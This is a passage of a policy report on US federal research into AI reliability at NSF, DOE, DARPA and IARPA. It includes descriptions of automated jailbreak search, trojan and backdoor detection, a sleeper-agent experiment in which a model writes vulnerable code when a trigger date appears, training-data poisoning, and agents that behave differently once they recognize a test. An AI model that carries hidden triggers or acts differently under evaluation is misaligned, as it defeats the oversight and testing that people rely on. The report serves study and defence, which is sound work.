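The unanimous committee vote is weak evidence that the bill will pass. The same committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but that version never became law. By 17 September 2026, none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, though Obernolte thought a combined bill might get a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In late November, he still hoped the House would pass the AI package before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026). If Congress does not finish by then, the sponsors will have to start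 again under Democratic majorities in both chambers.

### Cancelled grants and a closing directorate

In April 2025 NSF began cancelling existing grants. By 21 April it had ended more than 400, according to Miller and Zimmer (2025). One was a grant to Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder to help people understand AI. NSF gave her no reason, and she suspected that the word "misinformation" in the grant's summary was a factor.

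Records obtained by a legal advocacy group make her guess more plausible. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages from Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF for the administration's cost-cutting group, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). On 19 May 2025 Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to end. He also appears to have recommended cancelling grants from programmes that Congress had required NSF to run.

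Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, had told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. The White House said he had been speaking only for his own office. It also said DOGE had given agencies guidance in line with Trump's order against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

The cancellations do not seem to have been aimed at AI reliability, but reliability researchers often use the same words as researchers in fields the administration dislikes. Zhao and Zhang, for example, say their measures could help "mitigate misinformation", by which they mean false statements from a language model. An official who chooses which grants to cancel by keyword could cancel such a project by mistake. Cancellation also undermines NSF's way of working, because a team that hires doctoral students for a three-year project needs to know that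 the money will last that long.

In April 2026 NSF announced that it would close its Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences Directorate in fiscal year 2027. The directorate distributes about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of federal grants in those fields, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'* notes that Congress had told NSF not to cut the directorate's budget by more than 5%, in a report accompanying the agency's January 2026 appropriation. Researchers sued in late 2026 to stop the closure, arguing that NSF's leaders lacked the authority to make the decision and gave no official rationale. The White House has defended the administration's emphasis on the "hard sciences".

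The closure matters for AI reliability because some important questions are about people. Computer scientists can measure how often the pharmacy agent makes a mistake, but psychologists are better placed to study whether a tired pharmacist notices. The complaint lists the use and effects of AI among the subjects that would lose funding.

NSF has had no Senate-confirmed director since April 2025. Its chief of staff, Brian Stone, has been performing the director's duties and is due to retire at the end of 2026. Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, has not had a confirmation hearing. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues that NSF has lost its standing within the executive branch, while the congressional committees that set its budget have kept defending it.

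### What grants do well, and where they fall short

The first $10.9 million in grants from the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program went to teams from 15 institutions, whose methods range from mathematical guarantees to stress tests. This variety is useful because nobody knows which approach will work for the next kind of AI system. A single laboratory with one research plan would find it hard to cover as many approaches.

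NSF's grants also train people whom CAISI, NIST and companies might later hire. Zhao and Zhang planned to use their results in two existing courses and to start a graduate course on trustworthy AI. The Workforce for AI Trust Act, which the House Science Committee approved 35 to 0 in June 2026, would have NSF fund fellowships for people who build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI systems. Other policies are working against this training. *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers* (Nadworny, 2026) reports that many research institutions have shrunk or closed doctoral programmes and that fewer international students are enrolling in American graduate programmes.

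Outsiders can also check NSF-funded results more easily than CAISI's unpublished assessments. Researchers on NSF grants normally publish their methods, and the Illinois team planned to test its work with open-source software.

A weakness of NSF funding is its slow pace. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program made its first awards eight months after its solicitation. The projects then run for three or four years, during which companies may release several generations of models. The delay matters little for a general method of measuring consistency, but a study of one model's faults could be out of date before it is published.

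The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NSF move faster by using its EAGER grants, which are meant for early exploratory ideas, and its RAPID grants, which are meant for urgent research. It points out that more than 10% of projects under an earlier fast-grant programme led to transformative results. That is encouraging, but without the same figure for ordinary grants, it does not show that fast grants do better. The Federation also proposes a fellowship that would fund young researchers and recruit others for fixed terms to run fast grants. It would cost about $40 million a year, including grants.

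Lack of access to frontier models is harder to fix. Zhao and Zhang can retrain an open model to make it less likely to state falsehoods, but with a closed model they can only change the prompts. The Northeastern platform can show the internal computations only of models whose weights are available, and more computing from NAIRR would not give researchers access to the weights of closed models.

The handicap is smaller for some questions than for others. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American models, so academics have fairly capable models for studying why language models in general misread reworded instructions. But they need a company's cooperation to find out whether its newest closed model can find dangerous software flaws, or how well its screening programs work.

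The Federation proposes a research consortium under NSF and DARPA. The government would pay for staff, universities would supply researchers, and companies would contribute computing credits, engineers and access to their models. In return, companies would get early use of the results and keep full commercial rights. Companies could decide which models to share, so researchers might get the least access to the models that most need independent study.

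## What do the Department of Energy and its laboratories contribute?

DOE can run tests on AI models that NIST and NSF cannot, because it has some of the world's fastest computers, laboratories that handle classified information, and staff who design nuclear weapons. Its laboratories search models for weaknesses, test AI for electricity networks, and judge whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But DOE's flagship AI programme, the Genesis Mission, mainly uses AI to speed up science, and only a small part concerns whether AI is reliable.

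### What the laboratories have

DOE has 17 national laboratories with more than 87,000 employees, according to *Science and Technology on a Mission* (Antoun, 2026). All but one are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), so they can pay more than the civil service. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, has about 9,340 employees and an annual budget of about $3.7 billion.

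The supercomputers let researchers run thousands of tests at once. The classified facilities and cleared staff matter because the people who can judge a chatbot's advice on nuclear weapons are not allowed to discuss it outside a secure building. DOE employs many of those people, and some of them advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* does not list DOE among the departments taking part in the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409.

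### Oak Ridge: automated attacks on a supercomputer

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023, as Ballard (2023) reported in *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*. That was before the government announced the AI Safety Institute. The center studies how attackers could exploit AI systems and how to prevent such attacks.

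One of its projects, Photon, automates the search for attacks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* explains that the program begins by trying attacks from the scientific literature on a model. It then refines the ones that work while continuing to look for other weaknesses, and stops when further attacks no longer worsen the model's performance. Photon runs many attacks at once on Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer, and shares results among them so that the others can build on an attack that works well.

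Photon can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, and it kept more than 95% of the capacity of 1,920 graphics processors in use. Oak Ridge says human testers could need years to try that many prompts. That is plausible for one person, who would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, at five minutes per prompt. A team of ten could do it in three months and would probably choose its prompts more carefully.

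These figures describe how fast Photon works. Oak Ridge National Laboratory does not report what share of the prompts succeeded or how many distinct weaknesses they exposed, and a thousand successful prompts may all exploit the same flaw. Photon's success rate would not show how often a model fails in ordinary use, a limit it shares with the University of Virginia's search for rare driving failures. Oak Ridge, like university researchers, would need a developer's cooperation to attack a closed model at this speed.

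### Livermore: testing AI for the electricity network

Livermore has built two testbeds with DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response. The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026. A utility can upload a model that it uses to plan or manage its network, run a range of attacks on it, and compare the results with those for other models. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the tests estimate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly, behave unsafely, or reveal private data, and how it performs when something else fails. NIST's Dioptra software also measures how attacks degrade a model, but Mjölnir can show how the damage would affect an energy system.

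The second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July 2026 and is for language models and agents. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model, but the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's performance also depends on the system's instructions, the user's prompt, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools, and the environment it works in.

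Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more of these components and keep the others fixed. Suppose a utility's agent diagnoses faults, and each of the six components has three possible versions. Changing one component at a time takes 13 configurations, including the starting one, while trying every combination takes 729. The shorter test takes much less work, but it would miss an agent that handles a new tool or a reworded prompt separately and fails when given both.

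In "limit discovery", testers make a task harder until the model fails. For example, they might give an agent one alarm to diagnose, then two, then five. They would need to repeat each level several times to find where the agent's performance starts to fall.

These methods come closer to measuring reliability than most of CAISI's published tests do, because they can show which changes in working conditions make an agent fail. The hospital pharmacy could test its ordering agent the same way, by renaming catalogue columns, or by adding suppliers until the agent starts to make mistakes. But Stormbreaker is meant for energy systems, and neither of DOE's announcements gives results for any particular model.

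### Other laboratories

Seven laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes them mainly as places to develop and test hardware and applications for the department's larger computers. DOE teams also use testbeds to red-team AI models.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, takes part in a project on AI that detects attacks on groups of small energy sources, such as solar panels. According to NLR's *Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence*, the laboratory's job is to attack the AI in a simulated network to look for weaknesses. An attacker who fooled the detector could interfere with the energy sources unnoticed.

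Pacific Northwest and Argonne, two other large laboratories, mostly use AI in their Genesis Mission roles. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), Pacific Northwest is developing AI for automated experiments in chemistry, materials and biology, for faster environmental permits and for secure electricity networks. Argonne is part of a project that applies AI to nuclear reactors. Both laboratories therefore need reliable AI, but this does not show that either has a programme to measure reliability.

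### Testing chatbots for nuclear risk

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its specialists tested whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before.

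After a year of this work, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a program that separates concerning conversations from harmless ones. The project was announced on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Building the classifier was difficult because NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with NNSA.

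Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how NNSA and Anthropic got around this. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept its secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the cycle.

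The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These three numbers imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. The classifier made no mistakes on the harmless prompts, so if the share of concerning prompts is *p*, its overall error rate is 0.052*p*. Setting this equal to 3.8% gives *p* ≈ 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If the figures come from about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

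Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. At that error rate, if one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics were concerning, then in 100,000 conversations the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. More than nine out of ten flags would be false alarms.

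The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic used it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier may work well as a first filter, but its accuracy on artificial prompts is a poor guide to how many flags someone would have to review.

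The 94.8% figure has a similar limitation. The test prompts came from NNSA's examples, and someone trying to build a weapon might phrase questions differently or spread them over many conversations that each look innocent. Anthropic reports that in actual use the classifier caught prompts from the company's own red team, whose members did not know it was running, but it does not say how many prompts they tried or how many got through. The company also does not publish what NNSA's red-teaming found about the models themselves, although some of those findings are presumably secret for good reason.

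The partnership is still a good example of what DOE can add, because Anthropic could not have written a reliable list of warning signs by itself and NNSA could not have put a filter into Claude. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way.

Politics can interrupt such work. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. NNSA told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). If the dispute also ends joint safety tests, the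 government loses information about a frontier model that millions of people can still use.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy (2025), the goal is to make American scientists and engineers twice as productive, and their work twice as influential, within ten years. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is in charge of carrying it out, and Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs it.

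The main component is a computing platform that will combine the laboratories' supercomputers, AI models and the government's scientific data. A scientist could use it to have an AI agent propose a new material, simulate its properties and plan an experiment to check the result. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, the order's six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.

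DOE needs companies for much of this work. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Google, Oracle and Microsoft, according to Edwards (2026) in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) also lists AMD, Anthropic and OpenAI as partners, and explains that the Genesis Mission depends on access to technology companies' large AI supercomputers. In return, the companies get a prominent scientific use for their products and perhaps future customers.

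In March 2026 DOE invited proposals for about $294 million in funding. The call covered 21 areas, from manufacturing to nuclear physics, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). In July the department chose 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The winners will get access to the platform, including advanced models and software from the companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). A further round in October brought the total to 297.

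Other agencies are also taking part in the Genesis Mission. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for the mission across the government (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Some reports claim that Gil's office is diverting money from other research to pay for the mission, but he disputed this in an interview (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

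### How much of Genesis concerns the reliability of AI?

Very little of the mission contributes directly to AI reliability or safety, and neither is among its six priority fields. In February 2026 DOE published a list of 26 challenges for the mission, which it says include cybersecurity for AI-driven tools. That is one challenge in 26, or about 4%, but this is only a rough guide because the challenges do not all receive the same funding and cybersecurity is only part of reliability.

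The 12 larger awards that DOE announced in October 2026, worth $159 million in total, show the same emphasis. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes projects such as simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes, running particle accelerators and finding geothermal energy. The researchers may have to check their AI carefully, but the purpose of the projects is to produce scientific results.

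In *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil told FedScoop that people overlook that the Genesis Mission is "AI for something", such as science or engineering. He also said that every part of the work has teams that attack the system with AI and others that defend it. That should make the platform more secure, though it will help outsiders only if DOE shares what the teams learn.

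Some reliability work is done within projects that have other main goals. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for Prometheus, which uses AI to help design, license, build and operate nuclear reactors. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) says it will help protect the project's AI systems from attack. DOE also counts the Mjölnir testbed as part of the mission's progress, and a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories has a working group on developing and validating AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*. A count limited to dedicated reliability projects would leave out this work, and its cost is hard to estimate.

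AI does not always have to be reliable to be useful in science. If an AI proposes 100 enzymes and only five work, a laboratory that can test all 100 cheaply has gained five enzymes. An AI that gets only five of 100 reactor safety calculations right is useless, and possibly dangerous if nobody checks its work. Genesis will therefore produce the most useful evidence on reliability in projects such as Prometheus, where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. DOE could learn much more from these projects by requiring teams to report how often their AI failed and how they discovered the failures.

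In 2024, under President Biden, DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Like Genesis, FASST would have combined the laboratories' data and supercomputers and applied AI to science and national security, but it also had safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of its four main components. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish FASST, but the bill did not become law. Genesis later adopted much of the plan without making trustworthy AI as prominent a goal.

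### Can DOE both promote AI and judge it?

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, possibly DOE, and some bills would place an evaluation programme at DOE. Transformer reports that one reason is a conflict of interest at Commerce, whose mission of promoting economic growth could sometimes clash with safety. DOE's advantages are its national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

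That agreement is also a reason for concern. DOE is putting these companies' models into its own laboratories and has promised that AI will double the productivity of American science. If its evaluators found that a partner's model was unreliable or dangerous, they would embarrass both the company and the department. Gil told an audience in February 2026 that he expected successes in fields such as fusion to win over people who worry about AI's risks. That belief would be awkward for someone overseeing safety tests, though it may be reasonable for the head of Genesis.

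DOE's history supports the objection. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Many critics thought the commission put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress broke it up and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The parallel is inexact, because an office that only tests models has less power to favour an industry than one that grants licences. Still, a lenient test could do harm if buyers and officials relied on it.

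DOE's laboratories already judge products the department is responsible for. Every year, the directors of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia must report on whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable, and whether explosive tests are needed to settle any doubts. Before they report, teams of experts within the laboratories challenge the findings. By law, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must then pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged, and the president must forward them to Congress.

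This shows that people can give honest assessments inside a department with a stake in the answer, at least when the law protects what they write. CAISI has no such protection, as the reported halt to its publications illustrates. The laboratories also have some distance from politics because their scientists work for contractors. Livermore's contractor is a company whose partners are the University of California, Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum. But the distance is limited, because DOE awards that contract and provides most of the money.

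AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that weaken the reply. The government owns its weapons, so the laboratories can take them apart and know how they were designed, and they have studied similar designs for decades. AI companies own their models, decide how much access to give, and may replace a model within months. The Defense Department also has a strong interest in learning when a weapon does not work, whereas a company that supplies models to Genesis benefits from a favourable report.

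DOE could reduce the conflict by keeping its evaluators' budget and managers separate from those of Genesis, and by having a second laboratory review the evaluators' findings. Congress could require the evaluators to report to it directly, as the weapons laboratories in effect do. Several agencies could also jointly judge whether a model is safe enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have NIST, DOE's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI together, modelled partly on DOE's categories for nuclear facilities. DOE would contribute its knowledge of nuclear weapons but would not make the safety judgment alone.

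## What robustness research do DARPA and IARPA run?

DARPA and IARPA pay companies and universities to work on a defined technical problem for a few years, and usually have a separate team test the results. Two of their programmes on attacks against AI have finished. DARPA's GARD dealt with inputs designed to make a model err, and IARPA's TrojAI dealt with hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Both produced tools or data that outsiders can use, but the problems remain unsolved.

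DARPA is currently looking for mathematical guarantees of what AI can do and testing how well military systems withstand attack. DARPA, NSF and CAISI have also started AI Forge, the research programme that the AI Action Plan recommended. CAISI and, for cyber capabilities, the National Security Agency are responsible for testing frontier models before release.

### How a programme works

Each programme has a manager, typically a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for a few years. GARD's first manager was Hava Siegelmann. A later manager, Bruce Draper, is a computer science professor at Colorado State University, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*.

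The manager publishes a technical goal and chooses several teams to pursue it. Different teams often do the building and the testing. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* explains that in AIQ, DARPA's programme on mathematical guarantees, some contractors develop the theory while others, alongside a government team, evaluate it on AI models. Payment can depend on progress. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that contractors in CLARA, a newer programme on combining machine learning with logical reasoning, will be paid for demonstrations, reports and taking part in events such as competitive hackathons.

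An NSF grant gives researchers much more freedom than a DARPA program does. A professor with a grant to study why language models misread reworded requests can follow an unexpected finding. A DARPA manager would be more likely to set a target, such as halving the error rate on reworded requests, and give every team the same test. The manager can then see which approach works best, but teams have little reason to work on anything the test doesn't measure.

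The difference depends more on who directs the work than on the legal form of the award. DARPA's solicitation for *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* allowed grants as well as contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions.

### GARD: defences against deceptive inputs

When DARPA (2019) launched GARD, it gave the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a person could still read but a self-driving car's model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Defences at the time protected against particular attacks their designers had in mind, and GARD was meant to produce defences that would also work against others.

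Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of several GARD teams under a four-year award. GARD researchers built Armory, a virtual testbed, to compare how defences perform against known attacks in realistic scenarios. Researchers can repeat a test in different scenarios to see whether a defence that works in one also works in others. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD worked to develop further, according to DARPA (2021). ART covers four kinds of attack: misleading a trained model, poisoning its training data, copying the model, and inferring private information from it.

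Tests that use known attacks are repeatable, but they are a weak measure of GARD's main goal, because a defence could withstand every attack in the library and still fail against a new one. CAISI addressed this in its tests of GLM-5.2 by adding an automated attacker.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* credits researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the tools that GARD released. These include training materials and APRICOT, a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that confuse a model when they appear in a scene. GARD's tools made it much easier to test whether a defence works, but the program did not settle how to build one that works in general, and DARPA made adversarial robustness a priority again in 2026.

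### TrojAI: hidden triggers in models

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and can set off with a trigger. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) describe a model trained on a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes ordinary tests, but an attacker can make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by adding a yellow sticker. The attacker creates this weakness in advance, whereas GARD's attackers had to find one in a finished model.

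IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to detect trojans in models after training, because organizations often use models from outside suppliers without seeing the training data. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of trojans.

NIST was one of the testing partners, along with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and others. The testers trained collections of models, some clean and some with trojans, and published part of each collection so that teams could develop detectors. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and outsiders could also enter.

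The leaderboard score penalizes misplaced confidence. A detector that gives probability *q* to the correct answer has a loss of −ln *q*. If it gives a 90% probability that a model has a trojan, its loss is about 0.11 if the model has one and 2.30 if it doesn't. A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. In NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), two of the entries have what appear to be losses of about 0.40 and 0.41, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about two-thirds every time.

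Repeated entries can inflate a leaderboard score, so NIST checked the results on a second hidden set. Several teams met the programme's success criteria on this set too, so their detectors had generalised to new models from the same round. However, NIST warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not show how well a detector works in general.

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), supports that warning. Detectors for image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took a lot of work. The rounds began with image classification and later covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, cybersecurity and, in 2024, large language models.

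Weight analysis, one of the two main methods that emerged, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the trace of a trojan is too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour. For the traffic sign model, a tester could calculate the smallest change that makes the model classify any picture as a speed limit sign. A clean model should need a large change, so if a small yellow square is enough, the tester has probably found a trojan. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models, but it takes much more computing.

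Finding a trigger is far harder in text than in images. A tester can adjust a pixel's colour slightly and see whether the model moves closer to the bad behaviour, but words can't be adjusted gradually. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, which would take about four years to test at a million a second. More efficient searches can skip most of them, but the trigger may not be a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and some of it taught the model to recognize its trigger better. The report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

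An attacker may not need to control much of the training data. In another experiment the report reviews, researchers poisoned 0.1% of a language model's initial training data. For three of four attack goals, the effects survived later training meant to make models helpful and safe.

Removing a trojan is also unsolved. The methods teams tried in 2024 can reduce the threat, but the owner of a repaired model cannot be certain it is clean. The report recommends several layers of protection, including checks on where a model came from and monitoring while it runs. It also recommends that a dedicated red team or certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems.

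Perhaps the most useful finding for ordinary reliability was that models develop "natural" trojans without an attacker. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. In the hospital pharmacy, if most of the in-date packages in the training photographs had blue labels, the camera might accept any package with a blue label, including expired ones. An attacker could exploit this, but it would also cause mistakes when nobody was attacking. Some of TrojAI's methods can help find such faults, and so make a system more reliable in normal use.

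### AIQ: guarantees about what AI can do

DARPA (2024) announced AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) to develop mathematical foundations for assessing generative AI. Its hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. The programme's manager, Shafto, argues in *Combining theory and benchmarks* that almost all evaluation today means trying a model on examples, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

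Getting 59 test orders right in a row gives the pharmacy a limited statistical guarantee, but it does not cover other kinds of orders, and the results do not show why the agent succeeds. The kind of theory AIQ researchers are looking for might let the pharmacy use tests on one set of catalogues to predict how the agent would do on another.

According to GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary on a grant-listing website, the programme considers specific problems, classes of problems, and "natural classes" of problems. For example, 37 + 48 is a specific problem, and adding any two two-digit numbers is a class of problems. A guarantee for the class is much more valuable because nobody has to test each sum, but it requires understanding how the model adds.

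DARPA awarded the research institute SRI International a contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework and test AI models for the programme. Shafto reviewed the first year's progress in a 2026 talk, but it is too early to say whether the hypothesis holds. A proof about a language model also needs assumptions about the inputs, and the pharmacy would have to check whether those assumptions hold in its storeroom.

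### SABER: attacking military AI in the field

The SABER program is much closer to use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* notes that researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or under controlled physical conditions. A patch that fools a vehicle's camera in a laboratory may fail in dust or poor light, but it may work better than expected when an attacker also jams radio signals or hacks the vehicle's computers. DARPA considers the real risks to military systems largely unknown.

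DARPA's SABER programme, announced in early 2025, is building a red team to evaluate military AI systems. CDO Magazine's *DARPA Announces SABER Program to Evaluate AI Battle Systems* (2025) reports that the team will assess autonomous ground and air systems that the military expects to deploy within one to three years. Contractors usually compete with each other, but SABER combines them in a single red team. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team gets different amounts of information about its targets in different tests, to show how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge.

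The targets include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. Having several sensors can help or hurt the defender, depending on the attacker's goal. Suppose the vehicle stops if either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, and an attacker can fool the camera 60% of the time and the lidar 30% of the time, independently, whether hiding a real obstacle or faking one. Making the vehicle hit a real obstacle requires fooling both sensors, which works 18% of the time, while making it stop for an imaginary obstacle requires fooling only one sensor, which works 72% of the time.

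SABER does not appear to have published any test results. It may never publish the most important ones, because a detailed account of how to disable an American vehicle would help adversaries.

### AI Forge: what became of the Action Plan's recommendation

The AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The resulting programme is AI Forge. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on research problems. On 1 June, the programme published 15 of these problems in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which argues that companies neglect them because they "lack immediate commercial payoff".

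The interpretability work is meant to let operators predict when a model will fail and trace the cause afterwards, including failures that build up over a long series of actions. The control work covers ways to confine an agent, correct it while it is running, and make it ask for help when it is unsure. It also covers better tests, because an agent may behave differently once it recognizes a test. The adversarial robustness work aims at systems that keep working while an opponent adapts its attacks.

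AI Forge closely resembles the consortium that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, with university researchers, government money, and computing and models from companies. The non-profit Riverside Research administers it, and a governing council chooses the projects. GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that awards last 12 months and that a first-round project could cost up to $1.5 million, excluding computing. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had the same limit for four-year projects.

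A year is enough to build a prototype or test an existing idea on larger models, but it is short for basic questions such as what causes a model's decisions, especially if the team has to hire first. Teams also demonstrate their results to the same council that selected them, so the programme seems to lack the independent testing that made TrojAI's results credible.

Access to models could be AI Forge's main advantage over ordinary grants. GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the computing or model credits they need, but does not say whether they will have access to a closed model's weights. Without that access, teams that study a model's internal computations will have to use open-weight models, which they could already do without AI Forge.

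Nearly 130 universities responded to the programme's first call for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. The first round has closed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the second round's nine research problems and its fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns whether people are still justified in trusting a system as conditions change. But the undated GovSignals page with the terms shows no active projects, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026. The government has launched the recommended programme, but the research has yet to produce public results.

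### What reaches civilian users

Civilian developers can reuse methods and data more easily than findings about particular weapons. For example, a developer can download Armory and ART and test a medical imaging model with the same kinds of attack that concern the military. The tools contain attacks as well as defences, so releasing them carries some risk, but developers need attacks to test their defences.

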